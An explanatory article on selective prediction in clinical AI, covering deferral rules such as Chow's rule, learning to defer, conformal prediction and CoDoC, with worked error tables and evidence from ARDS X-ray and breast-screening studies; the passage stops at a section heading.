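# Selective Prediction in Clinical Care: What Happens When an AI Defers to Clinicians

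## What selective prediction is and where it enters clinical work

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model gives an output on some cases and withholds it on others. In medicine, the withheld cases go to a clinician, and leaving a case, or one question within it, to the clinician is usually called "deferral". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work that Chow and Hellman published in 1970. It is also called abstention, classification with a reject option and learning to defer. The approach appeals in medicine because ordinary models return an answer for every input, even when they have little basis for one. A system that withholds those answers should make fewer harmful mistakes, and in some designs it also spares clinicians the easy cases. How well this works depends on both the clinician and the model, but researchers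 have studied the model far more closely.

### One X-ray, three arrangements

Doctors treating a patient on a ventilator in intensive care may want to know whether a chest X-ray shows acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure that kills about 40% of the people who develop it. They look for clouding in both lungs, but they are not very reliable at spotting it. Without AI, a physician looks at the X-ray and the rest of the patient's record and decides.

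When a model advises on every case, the physician also sees a score that rises with the estimated probability of ARDS, but still makes the decision. The score can correct an oversight, but if it is wrong, it can also lead the physician to abandon a correct reading. This tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong is called "automation bias".

In the last arrangement, the model gives an output only when its score is clearly high or low. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) evaluates such a scheme for ARDS, using 414 X-rays from 115 patients at the University of Michigan. The scheme recorded ARDS when the model's estimated probability was 0.643 or above and no ARDS when it was below 0.357. The model classified 79.2% of the X-rays under these rules, and the rest went to a physician.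 The scheme's accuracy was 0.869, compared with 0.808 for physicians alone and 0.847 for the model alone, but the sample is small and the confidence intervals overlap. The study applied the scheme retrospectively to readings physicians had already made, so no physician worked under it.

### Counting the errors

The two cut-offs in that scheme are called thresholds, and together they set the system's operating point. Moving them changes how many cases the model answers and how often it is wrong. The table below covers 1,000 X-rays, 200 of which show the condition. Its round numbers are invented but roughly follow the proportions in the ARDS study.

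| | Model records ARDS | Model records no ARDS | Deferred to physician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARDS present | 120 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| ARDS absent | 60 | 600 | 140 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 620 | 200 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is the model's error rate on those cases. The model got 20 + 60 = 80 of the 800 wrong, so its selective risk is 10%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines these terms formally. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f(x) is the model's answer for input x, and g(x) is 1 if the system releases that answer and 0 if it withholds it. Coverage is the average of g(x) over all cases. Selective risk is the average of loss × g(x) over all cases, divided by coverage, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

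If developers widen the band of scores that triggers deferral, selective risk and coverage usually both fall. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to manage this tradeoff. Developers can set a maximum tolerable risk and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize risk.

Selective risk counts missed cases and false alarms together, although they have very different consequences for a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who are correctly flagged, and the false negative rate is the share who are missed. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who are correctly cleared, and the false positive rate is the share who are wrongly flagged. On the X-rays that the model answered, sensitivity is 120 of 140, or 86%, so the false negative rate is 14%. Specificity is 600 of 660, or 91%, so the false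 positive rate is 9%. The selective risk of 10% is lower than the false negative rate because most of the answered X-rays came from patients without ARDS.

The results for all 1,000 patients also depend on how physicians read the 200 deferred X-rays. Suppose they read 70% correctly, both for patients with ARDS and for those without it. Physicians in the ARDS study were about that accurate on the X-rays where the model was uncertain. They would catch 42 of the 60 deferred patients with ARDS and miss 18. Adding the model's 20 misses gives 38 missed out of 200 patients with ARDS, a false negative rate of 19%. This is the weighted average of the model's 14.3% miss rate on the 70% of ARDS patients it classified and the physicians' 30% miss rate on the other 30%.

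*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) reports a "wrong decision rate" that divides the model's errors by all cases, including those it didn't answer. In the table, that is 80 of 1,000, or 8%. A developer can lower this rate by having the model answer fewer cases, without improving the answers it still gives.

### Taking cases from people, or advice from cases

The ARDS scheme is an example of case routing, a workflow in which the AI settles some cases alone and clinicians see only the rest. The best-known versions come from breast screening. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed decision referral, in which a model gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1. Examinations below a lower threshold are classed as normal, those above an upper threshold are classed as suspicious, and a radiologist decides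 the rest. On past examinations from two German sites that had supplied no training data, one pair of thresholds would have raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 over a single radiologist, while correctly clearing 63.0% of examinations. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) describe a newer proposal from Norway, in which radiologists would read only the examinations that a model scores as high risk. On past data, that rule could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

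In a different workflow, advice withholding, clinicians see every case but the AI gives no advice on some of them. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for emergency departments. A second model, the auditor, checks the first model's predictions and hides those that look wrong or uncertain. The AI can also withhold only part of its advice on a case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) used a model that scores a breathless patient from 0 to 100 on each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A score of 50 separates unlikely from likely. The display can show two of the scores and replace the third with a notice that the model defers.

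One piece of software can serve either workflow. After the decision-referral calculation, the German company Vara's system went into use at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Radiologists at these sites still read every examination. The software tagged 59.4% of the examinations in the AI-supported group as normal and left the rest without a label. It raised an alert on a small, highly suspicious fraction if a radiologist had judged the examination harmless. Case routing, in which the tagged examinations would skip the radiologist, appears in the study only as a "fictitious scenario". Under it, no radiologist would have seen the examinations of 20 women in the AI-supported group who were diagnosed with breast cancer after radiologists sent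 their examinations for further review despite a normal tag.

That is the main reason evidence about one workflow does not carry over to the other. In case routing, no clinician reviews the cases the model answers, so the model's errors are final, but automation bias cannot affect those cases. A good result for advice withholding includes the corrections clinicians made to the model's output, which would be lost in a switch to case routing. A good result for case routing is not evidence that clinicians can resist a wrong score when they see one.

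Clinicians' caseloads differ too. Advice withholding leaves them with the same cases to read, and saves time only where a tag or score lets them read faster. Case routing leaves them with fewer cases and can change the mix. In the table, 20% of all the X-rays show ARDS, but 30% of the deferred ones do. The size and direction of that shift depend on the thresholds. Leibig and colleagues use a scheme that removes the clearest cancers along with the clearest normals, and they describe the share of cancers among their referred examinations as similar to that in the screened population.

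The two designs also differ in what a clinician can infer when the AI gives no advice. Under case routing, the case's arrival may be the only clue to the model's view. Under advice withholding, the clinician sees a blank beside scores for other patients, or for other questions about the same patient, and can compare them. Brown and colleagues raise two possibilities that their simulation could not test. Clinicians might ignore advice that appears only some of the time, or they might learn that a missing alert means a doubtful prediction and trust the alerts that do appear more than they should.

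### Why a system defers

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two grounds for withholding an output. One is ambiguity, where the training data included similar cases but the model cannot separate the possible answers. For example, clouding in both lungs can come from ARDS or heart failure, and the image may not hold enough information to show which. Ambiguity can also arise when the model is too simple to capture the pattern. More training data of the same kind would not help in either case. A common remedy, described in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), is to defer when the highest probability the model assigns to any answer falls below a threshold.

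Novelty is a different problem, which arises when an input is unlike anything in the training data. The patient may belong to a group the developers never sampled, or a broken sensor may have spoiled the image. A threshold on the model's own score offers weak protection because the model can return an extreme score even when its training gives no basis for one. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each new input with the training data and stops unfamiliar ones before they reach the model.

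Both of these reasons to defer concern only the model. A third is that the clinician is likely to do better, which requires comparing the two. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) describes an approach that automates a diagnosis only if the model's expected error is lower than the human's. Deferring an ambiguous X-ray may not help, because it can be hard for the physician too. In the ARDS study, deferring did help. On the X-rays where the model was uncertain, physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%. But these X-rays were also harder for the physicians, who were right on 80.8% of X-rays overall. The next section explains how a system estimates the model's and the clinician's expected error for each case.

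Sometimes no one could decide well yet, because a test result or part of the patient's history is missing. Yang and Wu object that a single "abstain" label merges this situation with one that needs a clinician's judgement. Whoever receives the case cannot tell from a bare notice of deferral whether to retake a spoiled image, order a missing test, or look more closely at an ambiguous image.

### The assumption behind the calculated benefits

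Most of the published benefits of selective prediction come from simulation. In the usual method, as Jabbour and colleagues describe it, researchers collect decisions from clinicians and from a model, separately, on the same set of past cases. They then combine the two, using the model's answer where it gives one and the clinician's recorded answer everywhere else. This assumes that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides as they would have without the AI.

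The ARDS result depends on the assumption that clinicians judge deferred cases as they would without AI, since the nine physicians who read the deferred X-rays did not know that a model had found them difficult. The decision-referral result depends on the same assumption, because Leibig and colleagues used decisions that radiologists had made in ordinary practice without AI. They treated the model's confident outputs as automatic partly to avoid guessing how radiologists and AI would interact, and they say that only a prospective study could show the effect on radiologists' decisions. Brown and colleagues do model how clinicians respond to advice they can see, using rules drawn from earlier research on computer alerts, but where the auditor hides a prediction, they keep the clinician's recorded decision.

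Some calculations assume that every deferred patient receives the correct diagnosis, as Liu and colleagues do when they report an overall score. With that assumption, accuracy in the table above would be 92%. If physicians were right on 70% of the deferred X-rays, it would be 86%.

Trials are slow and expensive, and an untested model can harm patients. Brown and colleagues defend simulation as a first screen for ideas that might deserve a trial, and this seems right for discarding weak designs. Simulation is much less reliable for predicting how many diagnoses a hospital will gain, because deferral can change how a clinician sees a case. The clinician may know that a model examined the patient and gave no answer, and may take this as a sign that the case is hard, or that nothing much is wrong.

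Early tests suggest that the assumption can be wrong in either direction. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals in wildlife-camera photographs that a model had deferred. Telling them that the model had deferred, without revealing its prediction, made them more accurate. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with 259 clinicians, which a later section covers in detail, clinicians missed more treatments when the model deferred.

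The table shows the effect of such a change. Suppose physicians would miss 18 of the 60 patients with ARDS on their own, but miss 24 when they know a case is deferred. The false negative rate for all 200 patients then rises from 19% to 22%, while coverage stays at 80% and selective risk stays at 10%.

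## How a system decides which cases to hand to a clinician

The simplest way to choose cases for deferral uses only the model's confidence. More elaborate methods also estimate how likely the clinician is to be right, which requires records that many hospitals do not keep.

### A price on each deferral

The oldest rule, Chow's rule from the 1970 work mentioned above, assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and c, a value between 0 and 1, to a deferral. Suppose a model estimates the probability of disease as p. The answer "disease" has an expected penalty of 1 − p, the probability that it is wrong, and the answer "no disease" has an expected penalty of p. Deferral always has a penalty of c, so it has the lowest expected penalty when p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues,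 2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers if p is below 0.2 or above 0.8 and defers otherwise. With more than two possible diagnoses, the system defers when the highest probability is 1 − c or less.

For two possible diagnoses, the penalty for deferring, c, has to be below 0.5. Choosing between them at random gives an average penalty of 0.5, so deferring is never worthwhile if its penalty is higher.

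The thresholds in the ARDS scheme, 0.357 and 0.643, are the ones Chow's rule gives for c = 0.357. A hospital that adopted them would in effect treat one wrong reading as about as bad as 2.8 deferrals, and a missed case of ARDS as no worse than a false alarm. Few clinicians would accept that missed cases and false alarms are equally bad, but the rule can be adapted to give them separate penalties. If the penalty is M for a missed case and F for a false alarm, clearing the patient has an expected penalty of p × M and flagging the patient has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × F. The system should then defer when p lies between c/M and 1 − c/F. With c = 0.2, F = 1 and M = 10, that band runs from 0.02 to 0.8. If M were also 1, it would run from 0.2 to 0.8, so the extra deferrals are all patients who probably do not have the disease.

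Chow's rule gives the lowest expected cost only if the model's scores are true probabilities. Scores estimated from data are not, so Hendrickx and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from the costs and the model's measured rates of true and false positives. Charoenphakdee and colleagues instead use the fact that the rule depends only on whether p is above or below c and 1 − c. In the c = 0.2 example, developers could penalize false positives and false negatives differently to train one classifier that calls disease whenever p exceeds 0.2 and another that calls it only when p exceeds 0.8. The system defers when the two classifiers disagree.

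Neither repair changes the fixed price. A constant c implies that a clinician is equally useful on every case, and that is often false.

### Adding the clinician's errors

The invented example below has 1,000 cases, sorted into three bands by the model's score. A clinician has also read every case without AI.

| Score band | Cases | AI errors | Clinician errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 2 | 14 |
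| Middle | 250 | 40 | 20 |
| High | 50 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 52 | 46 |

The clinician does slightly better than the AI overall, but only because of the middle band. If the system defers that band to the clinician and keeps the other two, there are 2 + 20 + 10 = 32 errors, compared with 52 for the AI alone and 46 for the clinician alone. The clinician reads 250 cases instead of 1,000.

Chow's rule cannot produce this solution. It depends only on the AI's error rate, which is 16% in the middle band and 20% in the high band, so it defers the high band first. If c is between 0.16 and 0.20, the system defers only the high band and makes 54 errors, which is worse than never deferring, because the clinician gets 24% of that band wrong. If c is slightly below 0.16, the system defers both bands and makes 34 errors with 300 human reads.

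The total of 32 errors depends on the clinician reading deferred cases as accurately as before. If the clinician made 34 mistakes in the middle band instead of 20, the combined system would do no better than the clinician alone.

Learning to defer replaces Chow's fixed penalty for deferring with an estimate of how likely the clinician is to be right about each case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever that likelihood is at least as high as the probability the model assigns to its best answer. They treat Chow's method as a special case in which the penalty for deferring is the same for every case.

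To learn this, a system needs training cases with three entries: the input, the true diagnosis and the clinician's decision. Mozannar and Sontag give an ordinary neural network one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible diagnoses. The network divides a total weight of 1 among all its outputs, and training minimizes this quantity, averaged over the cases:

−log(weight on the true diagnosis) − [clinician was right] × log(weight on "defer")

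The bracket equals 1 if the clinician was right and 0 if not. Every case therefore pushes weight towards the true diagnosis, and the cases that the clinician got right also push weight towards deferral. If a type of X-ray shows ARDS 70% of the time and the clinician reads it correctly 80% of the time, the average is smallest when the weights on "ARDS", "no ARDS" and "defer" are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. The system defers because "defer" has the largest weight.

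A simpler option is to train the diagnostic model first, train a second model to predict the clinician's errors, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag object that this fits the diagnostic model partly to cases the clinician will end up handling. In their illustration, an expert diagnoses the larger of two patient groups perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to fit both groups. Trained alone, the classifier fits neither group well, but training it together with the deferral rule allows it to fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. They expect joint training to help most when data are scarce or the model is small.

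Most tests of learning to defer use simulated readers, which researchers create by adding errors to the true diagnoses at a chosen rate. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. Different groups of up to ten radiologists had read the images, so the researchers combined the readings into one composite reader. Standard learning to defer was right on 92.0% of findings, the same as the AI alone, while the composite reader was right on 91.9%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small for the system to learn when to defer.

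The routers did much better with a third option, deferring to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. The radiologists had read the images both with and without that help, so the data already included their answers for both cases. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of decisions deferred. The best router reached the same accuracy even when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning which reader is best at which finding, and little from telling hard images from easy ones. That would still be useful, but a hospital could do the same with a short lookup table.

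Other systems choose among several clinicians. *MPD²-Router* (2026), designed for glaucoma screening, has one component that estimates whether a case needs a human and another that picks from the available experts.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from an error rate that the hospital is willing to accept, say 10%. Developers take past cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a large number means a bad miss. With 99 such cases, they sort the numbers and take the 90th smallest. (For n cases and an accepted error rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.)

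Suppose the 90th number is 0.65. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 0.35. If the model puts ARDS at 0.8, the list contains only ARDS, and the system can answer. If it puts ARDS at 0.5, the list contains both "ARDS" and "no ARDS", and the system defers.

This method guarantees that the true diagnosis will be on the list at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor and its scores are not true probabilities, though a poor model will produce more two-item lists and so more deferrals. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, the new patient's number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, and 90 of those positions are at or below the cut-off. This condition, called exchangeability, means that shuffling the old and new cases together would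 not change their statistics. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can violate this condition, and a later section covers how that affects performance.

The guarantee covers deferred cases too, so the error rate among the remaining cases can exceed 10%. A list that contains every possible diagnosis cannot be wrong. If 500 of 1,000 patients get such a list, all 100 permitted errors can fall on the other 500, making the selective risk 20%. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so if 5% of them have the disease, a system could leave it off every list and still meet the 10% limit. Developers can prevent this by calibrating separately on patients with and without the disease, provided they have enough of both.

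This procedure does not involve the clinician. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to route cases among several experts without training a separate deferral model. COMPOSER, a sepsis model described in a later section, uses conformal prediction to screen out unfamiliar patient data.

### CoDoC, a deferral rule for a locked model

Joint training of the kind Mozannar and Sontag propose is rarely possible in a hospital, because the diagnostic model usually arrives as a finished product and regulation or the vendor's property rights may forbid changing it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) for this situation. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and adds a small second model, which uses the first model's score to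 either accept its answer or send the case to the usual clinical process.

The second model, CoDoC, learns from a "tuning set" of past cases. Each case consists of the diagnostic model's score, the clinicians' opinion at the time, and the diagnosis that a biopsy or laboratory test later established. CoDoC never uses the images. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that a few hundred cases are typically enough.

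From the tuning set, CoDoC estimates an "advantage function", which measures how much the system gains by deferring at each score. Take a score below the threshold at which the diagnostic model calls disease. The model clears everyone there, so it is right about every healthy patient and wrong about every sick one. Deferral can gain only the sick patients whom the clinician would catch, and can lose only the healthy patients whom the clinician would wrongly flag:

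advantage = λ × (sick patients the clinician catches) − (1 − λ) × (healthy patients the clinician flags)

Above the threshold the model flags everyone, and the signs reverse:

advantage = (1 − λ) × (healthy patients the clinician clears) − λ × (sick patients the clinician misses)

Each quantity in brackets is a density, meaning the share of all sick patients, or of all healthy ones, who have roughly that score and whom the clinician judged that way. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive, which in practice is usually a band of intermediate scores, as in the 1,000-case example.

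The densities are hard to estimate because cancers are rare in screening, so a tuning set has few of them at any given score. The German decision-referral study searched directly for the pair of thresholds that worked best on past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that with little data, many pairs work equally well and the search offers no way to choose between them. They instead use kernel density estimation, which replaces each case with a small smooth bump on the score axis and adds the bumps together. The resulting advantage curve crosses zero at definite points, which become the edges of the deferral region. Too much smoothing would blur real differences between the AI and the clinician, so the researchers tried several amounts and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set.

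The two methods gave nearly identical results on the large datasets, but the smoothed version did better on a small American mammography dataset, where the tuning set had only 26 cancers.

#### The UK mammography test

For the main test, the researchers fitted CoDoC on 12,169 British screening cases, 243 of them cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose the settings. They then applied it to past mammograms from 25,856 women at two screening centres in England. Biopsies had confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. The researchers compared CoDoC with double reading, in which two radiologists assess each mammogram and a third gives an opinion where needed. When CoDoC deferred a case, they looked up the decision that double reading had reached.

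The abstract of *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023) reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false negative rate, with 66% less work for clinicians. The preprint's abstract gives the same two figures, but its results table implies a smaller fall in false positives. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, so the false positive rate fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about 20%. Rounding does not explain the gap. The preprint also reports a 15% fall in the recall rate, from 48 to 41 women per 1,000, which fits the lower figure, since recalls include women who do have cancer. The workload figure is consistent with the fall in human reads from 2.1 per case to 0.7.

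CoDoC could also defer to a single radiologist. In the setting that favoured specificity, this needed only 0.15 human reads per case. Specificity was slightly higher than with double reading, at 96.5%, and the preprint describes the result as more accurate. But sensitivity was 64.4%, against 67.6% for double reading, so a screening programme would miss more cancers.

#### Where deferral could not help

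The second test used data from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where 23,954 people at three centres had each had a chest X-ray and a genetic sputum test. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had independently read the X-rays to judge who needed the sputum test. Letting CoDoC choose between the AI and the radiologist improved three of the five systems, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. With those three, radiologists had to read roughly one in every three or four cases.

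For the two strongest AI systems, deferring to radiologists was no better than using the AI alone. To find out whether CoDoC was at fault, the researchers let it use up to ten separate deferral regions and fitted it directly to the test cases, which would invalidate an ordinary evaluation. Even then, deferral offered almost no gain. The radiologists were less accurate than these two systems, and no range of AI scores contained enough cases where the radiologists did better.

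This is one of the most useful results in the study because a hospital could run the same check on its own records before buying a deferral system. But the result applies only to rules that use only the score. A rule that also used the image or the patient's history might still find cases that a radiologist reads better.

All of this work was retrospective, and no clinician received a case from CoDoC. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". CoDoC models clinicians' errors in far more detail than Chow's rule does, but those errors come from clinicians working without CoDoC.

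### When the clinician's accuracy moves

Two papers from 2026 question whether clinicians have a stable error rate that a system can learn. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) considers tiredness and time of day. It cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's deferral rule also uses the case's position in the working day and whether the clinician's recent decisions were right. As the clinician tires, the model handles more cases itself.

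On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, this raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.837. (AUROC measures how well a system ranks patients with a finding above those without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The researchers had exaggerated the simulated fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real reading room would probably be smaller. They also note that the system learns how the reader is doing only from deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired reader, it cannot detect when the reader recovers. In medicine, this feedback can also be slow, because it can take years to learn whether a mammogram was read correctly. In a separate test on everyday photographs, however, withholding the feedback reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because the system had already learned the usual daily pattern.

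*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examines how deferral may change the mix of cases clinicians see. Models' predictions tend to be least certain for conditions that are rare in their training data, so deferral rules send clinicians a disproportionate number of these cases. In the paper's chest X-ray data, 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Three different rules, each set to defer about 10% of all X-rays, deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax.

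A follow-up experiment tested whether a lopsided set of cases affects the people who receive it. The 226 participants, all members of the public, classified 150 galaxy images that a model had deferred as "smooth" or "non-smooth". They classified 72% of the smooth images correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth, although the images came from the same pool. Participants in the groups given lopsided sets were more likely to switch answers wrongly after a long run of identical ones, perhaps because they expected a more even mix.

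Radiologists have training and some idea of how common a disease is, so the size of this effect may not carry over to them. But the result matters for learning to defer and CoDoC, because both methods estimate the clinician's accuracy from an ordinary caseload and then change that caseload. In the 1,000-case example, the clinician made the 20 errors in the middle band on a day that also included 700 easy cases.

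### What hospitals would need

Learning to defer and CoDoC need a record of opinions that clinicians formed without the AI, while Chow's rule and conformal prediction can run without one. A screening programme with double reading has such a record. An emergency department where a doctor glances at an X-ray and acts on it may have only a treatment decision, which also reflects the examination and the blood tests. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* mentions one partial remedy, Probabilistic L2D, which can learn even when some expert opinions are missing.

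Once case routing is in use, the hospital also stops collecting clinicians' opinions on the cases that the model answers, so it cannot tell whether deferring them would now be better. It would have to send a random sample of those cases to clinicians to keep the estimate current.

Patients who have the disease are also scarce. In the UK test, 1.6% of the women had a confirmed cancer. At that rate, a centre that screens 5,000 women a year would collect about 80 cancers from a year's mammograms, and would have to wait more than three years to match the study's follow-up. Those 80 would be spread across the whole range of scores. Small numbers make it hard to tell whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate. In the high band of the 1,000-case example, the AI made 10 errors and the clinician 12, and another 50 cases could easily reverse that difference. Smoothing helps by using information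 from neighbouring scores, and Dvijotham and colleagues report an improvement at a new American site after tuning on only 40 local cases. But smoothing cannot supply information about a kind of cancer that is missing from the tuning set.

The hardest input to supply may be a weight for each kind of error. The 1,000-case example counted all errors equally. Suppose that in the low band both of the AI's errors are missed cancers, while the clinician's 14 are one missed cancer and 13 false alarms. If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, the AI's errors there are as bad as 40 false alarms and the clinician's are as bad as 33. On errors alone, the system should now defer the low band as well, which raises human reads from 250 to 950. The same is true whenever a missed cancer is worse than 13 false alarms. No one can determine from a tuning set whether one fewer missed cancer justifies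 13 more false alarms and 700 more reads.

Dvijotham and colleagues did not specify how many false alarms would be acceptable for each extra cancer found. They chose the diagnostic model's threshold to reflect the balance that clinicians already struck between sensitivity and specificity, and then reported several settings for CoDoC. A screening programme would have to choose among them. Of two settings that defer to double reading, one has a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 95.1%, and the other has 68.3% and 96.9%. For every 1,000 women like those in the test, the first would find about 0.4 more cancers than the second and wrongly flag about 18 more women, which is roughly 40 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

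## Breast screening without a radiologist for the clearest cases

Breast screening suits case routing better than most areas of medicine. Almost all mammograms are normal, many European programmes have two radiologists read each one, and biopsies and later cancer diagnoses provide a fairly reliable check on the results. Researchers in Spain have tested a workflow in which radiologists do not read most examinations, and since September 2026 one company has had European certification for software that works this way.

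### Two readers and a meeting

In Germany's national programme, radiographers take four X-ray images, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman returns to routine screening. If either does, both readers discuss the images with a head radiologist at a "consensus conference". If the suspicion persists, the programme recalls her for further tests, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, and some women then have a biopsy.

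Eisemann and colleagues report on 461,818 women. For every 1,000 screened, about 118 examinations went to a conference, 42 women came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had breast cancer. Two radiologists read each examination, so they made 2,000 readings to find six cancers. Yao and Chae note that the second reader doubles the labour in a workflow where the great majority of results are negative.

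AI can be used at several points in this process. The table compares ordinary double reading with decision referral, three studies of AI in working screening programmes (PRAIM in Germany, AITIC in Spain and MASAI in Sweden), and the use for which Vara's software was certified in 2026.

| Arrangement | Who reads the examinations the AI rates least suspicious | Who reads the others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | Two radiologists, no AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
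| Decision referral, as simulated for one reader | No one | One radiologist, except that the AI decides the most suspicious |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, at least one of whom can see a "normal" tag | Two radiologists, with an alert if one passes a highly suspicious examination |
| AITIC | No one | Two radiologists with AI support |
| MASAI | One radiologist with AI support | Two radiologists with AI support |
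| Vara's certified use | No one | At least one radiologist |

### A weaker reader that knows its easy cases

Leibig and colleagues first compared their model with a single radiologist on every examination from their two outside test sites. The model found fewer of the cancers (84.6% against 87.2%) and had lower specificity (91.3% against 93.4%). They then tested decision referral, in which the same model classified only the clearest cases and a radiologist read the rest. This combination beat the radiologist alone on both measures, and the whole improvement came from choosing which cases the model classified.

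One pair of thresholds correctly cleared 73.8% of examinations and raised specificity by 2.5 percentage points over the radiologist, with almost no change in sensitivity. Another pair cleared only 44.5% of examinations, but it raised sensitivity by 6.1 points while lowering specificity by 2.4 points.

To guard against automation bias, the design also withheld from radiologists whether the model had found a referred examination suspicious or was merely unsure, so that they would form their own opinion first. If a radiologist then judged an examination to be normal when the model had found it highly suspicious, the software would show a warning, which Leibig and colleagues call a "safety net". Radiologists would still know which examinations the model had referred, because in practice those it cleared would arrive with a normal report already filled in.

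These results compare decision referral with one radiologist, but a screening programme uses two. The dataset contained only cancers that the programme had found, so a radiologist's 87.2% is a share of the cancers caught by double reading, which scores 100% by definition. The simulation also did not change the second reader's role, and that reader might catch a cancer that the software had wrongly cleared. If both readers used the software, it would clear the same cancer for both. Leibig and colleagues point out that this arrangement would save more work than replacing one reader entirely, but they leave its effect on accuracy to future research. Vara funded the study and employed several of its authors.

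### Tags and alerts in German screening

PRAIM studied Vara's software in routine use from July 2021 to February 2023, with 119 radiologists taking part. The "normal" tag appeared in the radiologist's worklist before anyone opened the examination. Vara had set the thresholds to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net on about 1.5%.

The AI group included examinations for which at least one of the two readers submitted a report through Vara's software. For 59% of the 260,739 women in that group, only one reader did. The control group contained the other 201,079 women. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Adjusted recall rates were nearly the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

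The safety net probably accounts for most of the extra cancers detected. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists using the software had already flagged 1,726 of these, so the alert appeared on the other 2,233. They changed their assessment on 1,077. After the consensus conferences, 541 of these women were recalled for tests, and 204 had cancer. That is 38% of these recalls, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

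Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This may be an overstatement, because the alert was based on one reader's opinion and the other reader may have flagged some of the same examinations. Even so, 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, which is close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. An alert is advice to a radiologist who has already read the examination, so PRAIM's main result provides little evidence about the value of deferral.

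Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. The researchers plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of those women had cancer. Follow-up should also help show how many of the extra cancers needed treatment. Radiologists found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct. Some of these would never become dangerous, and treating those harms women without helping them. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

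#### Cancers behind the "normal" tag

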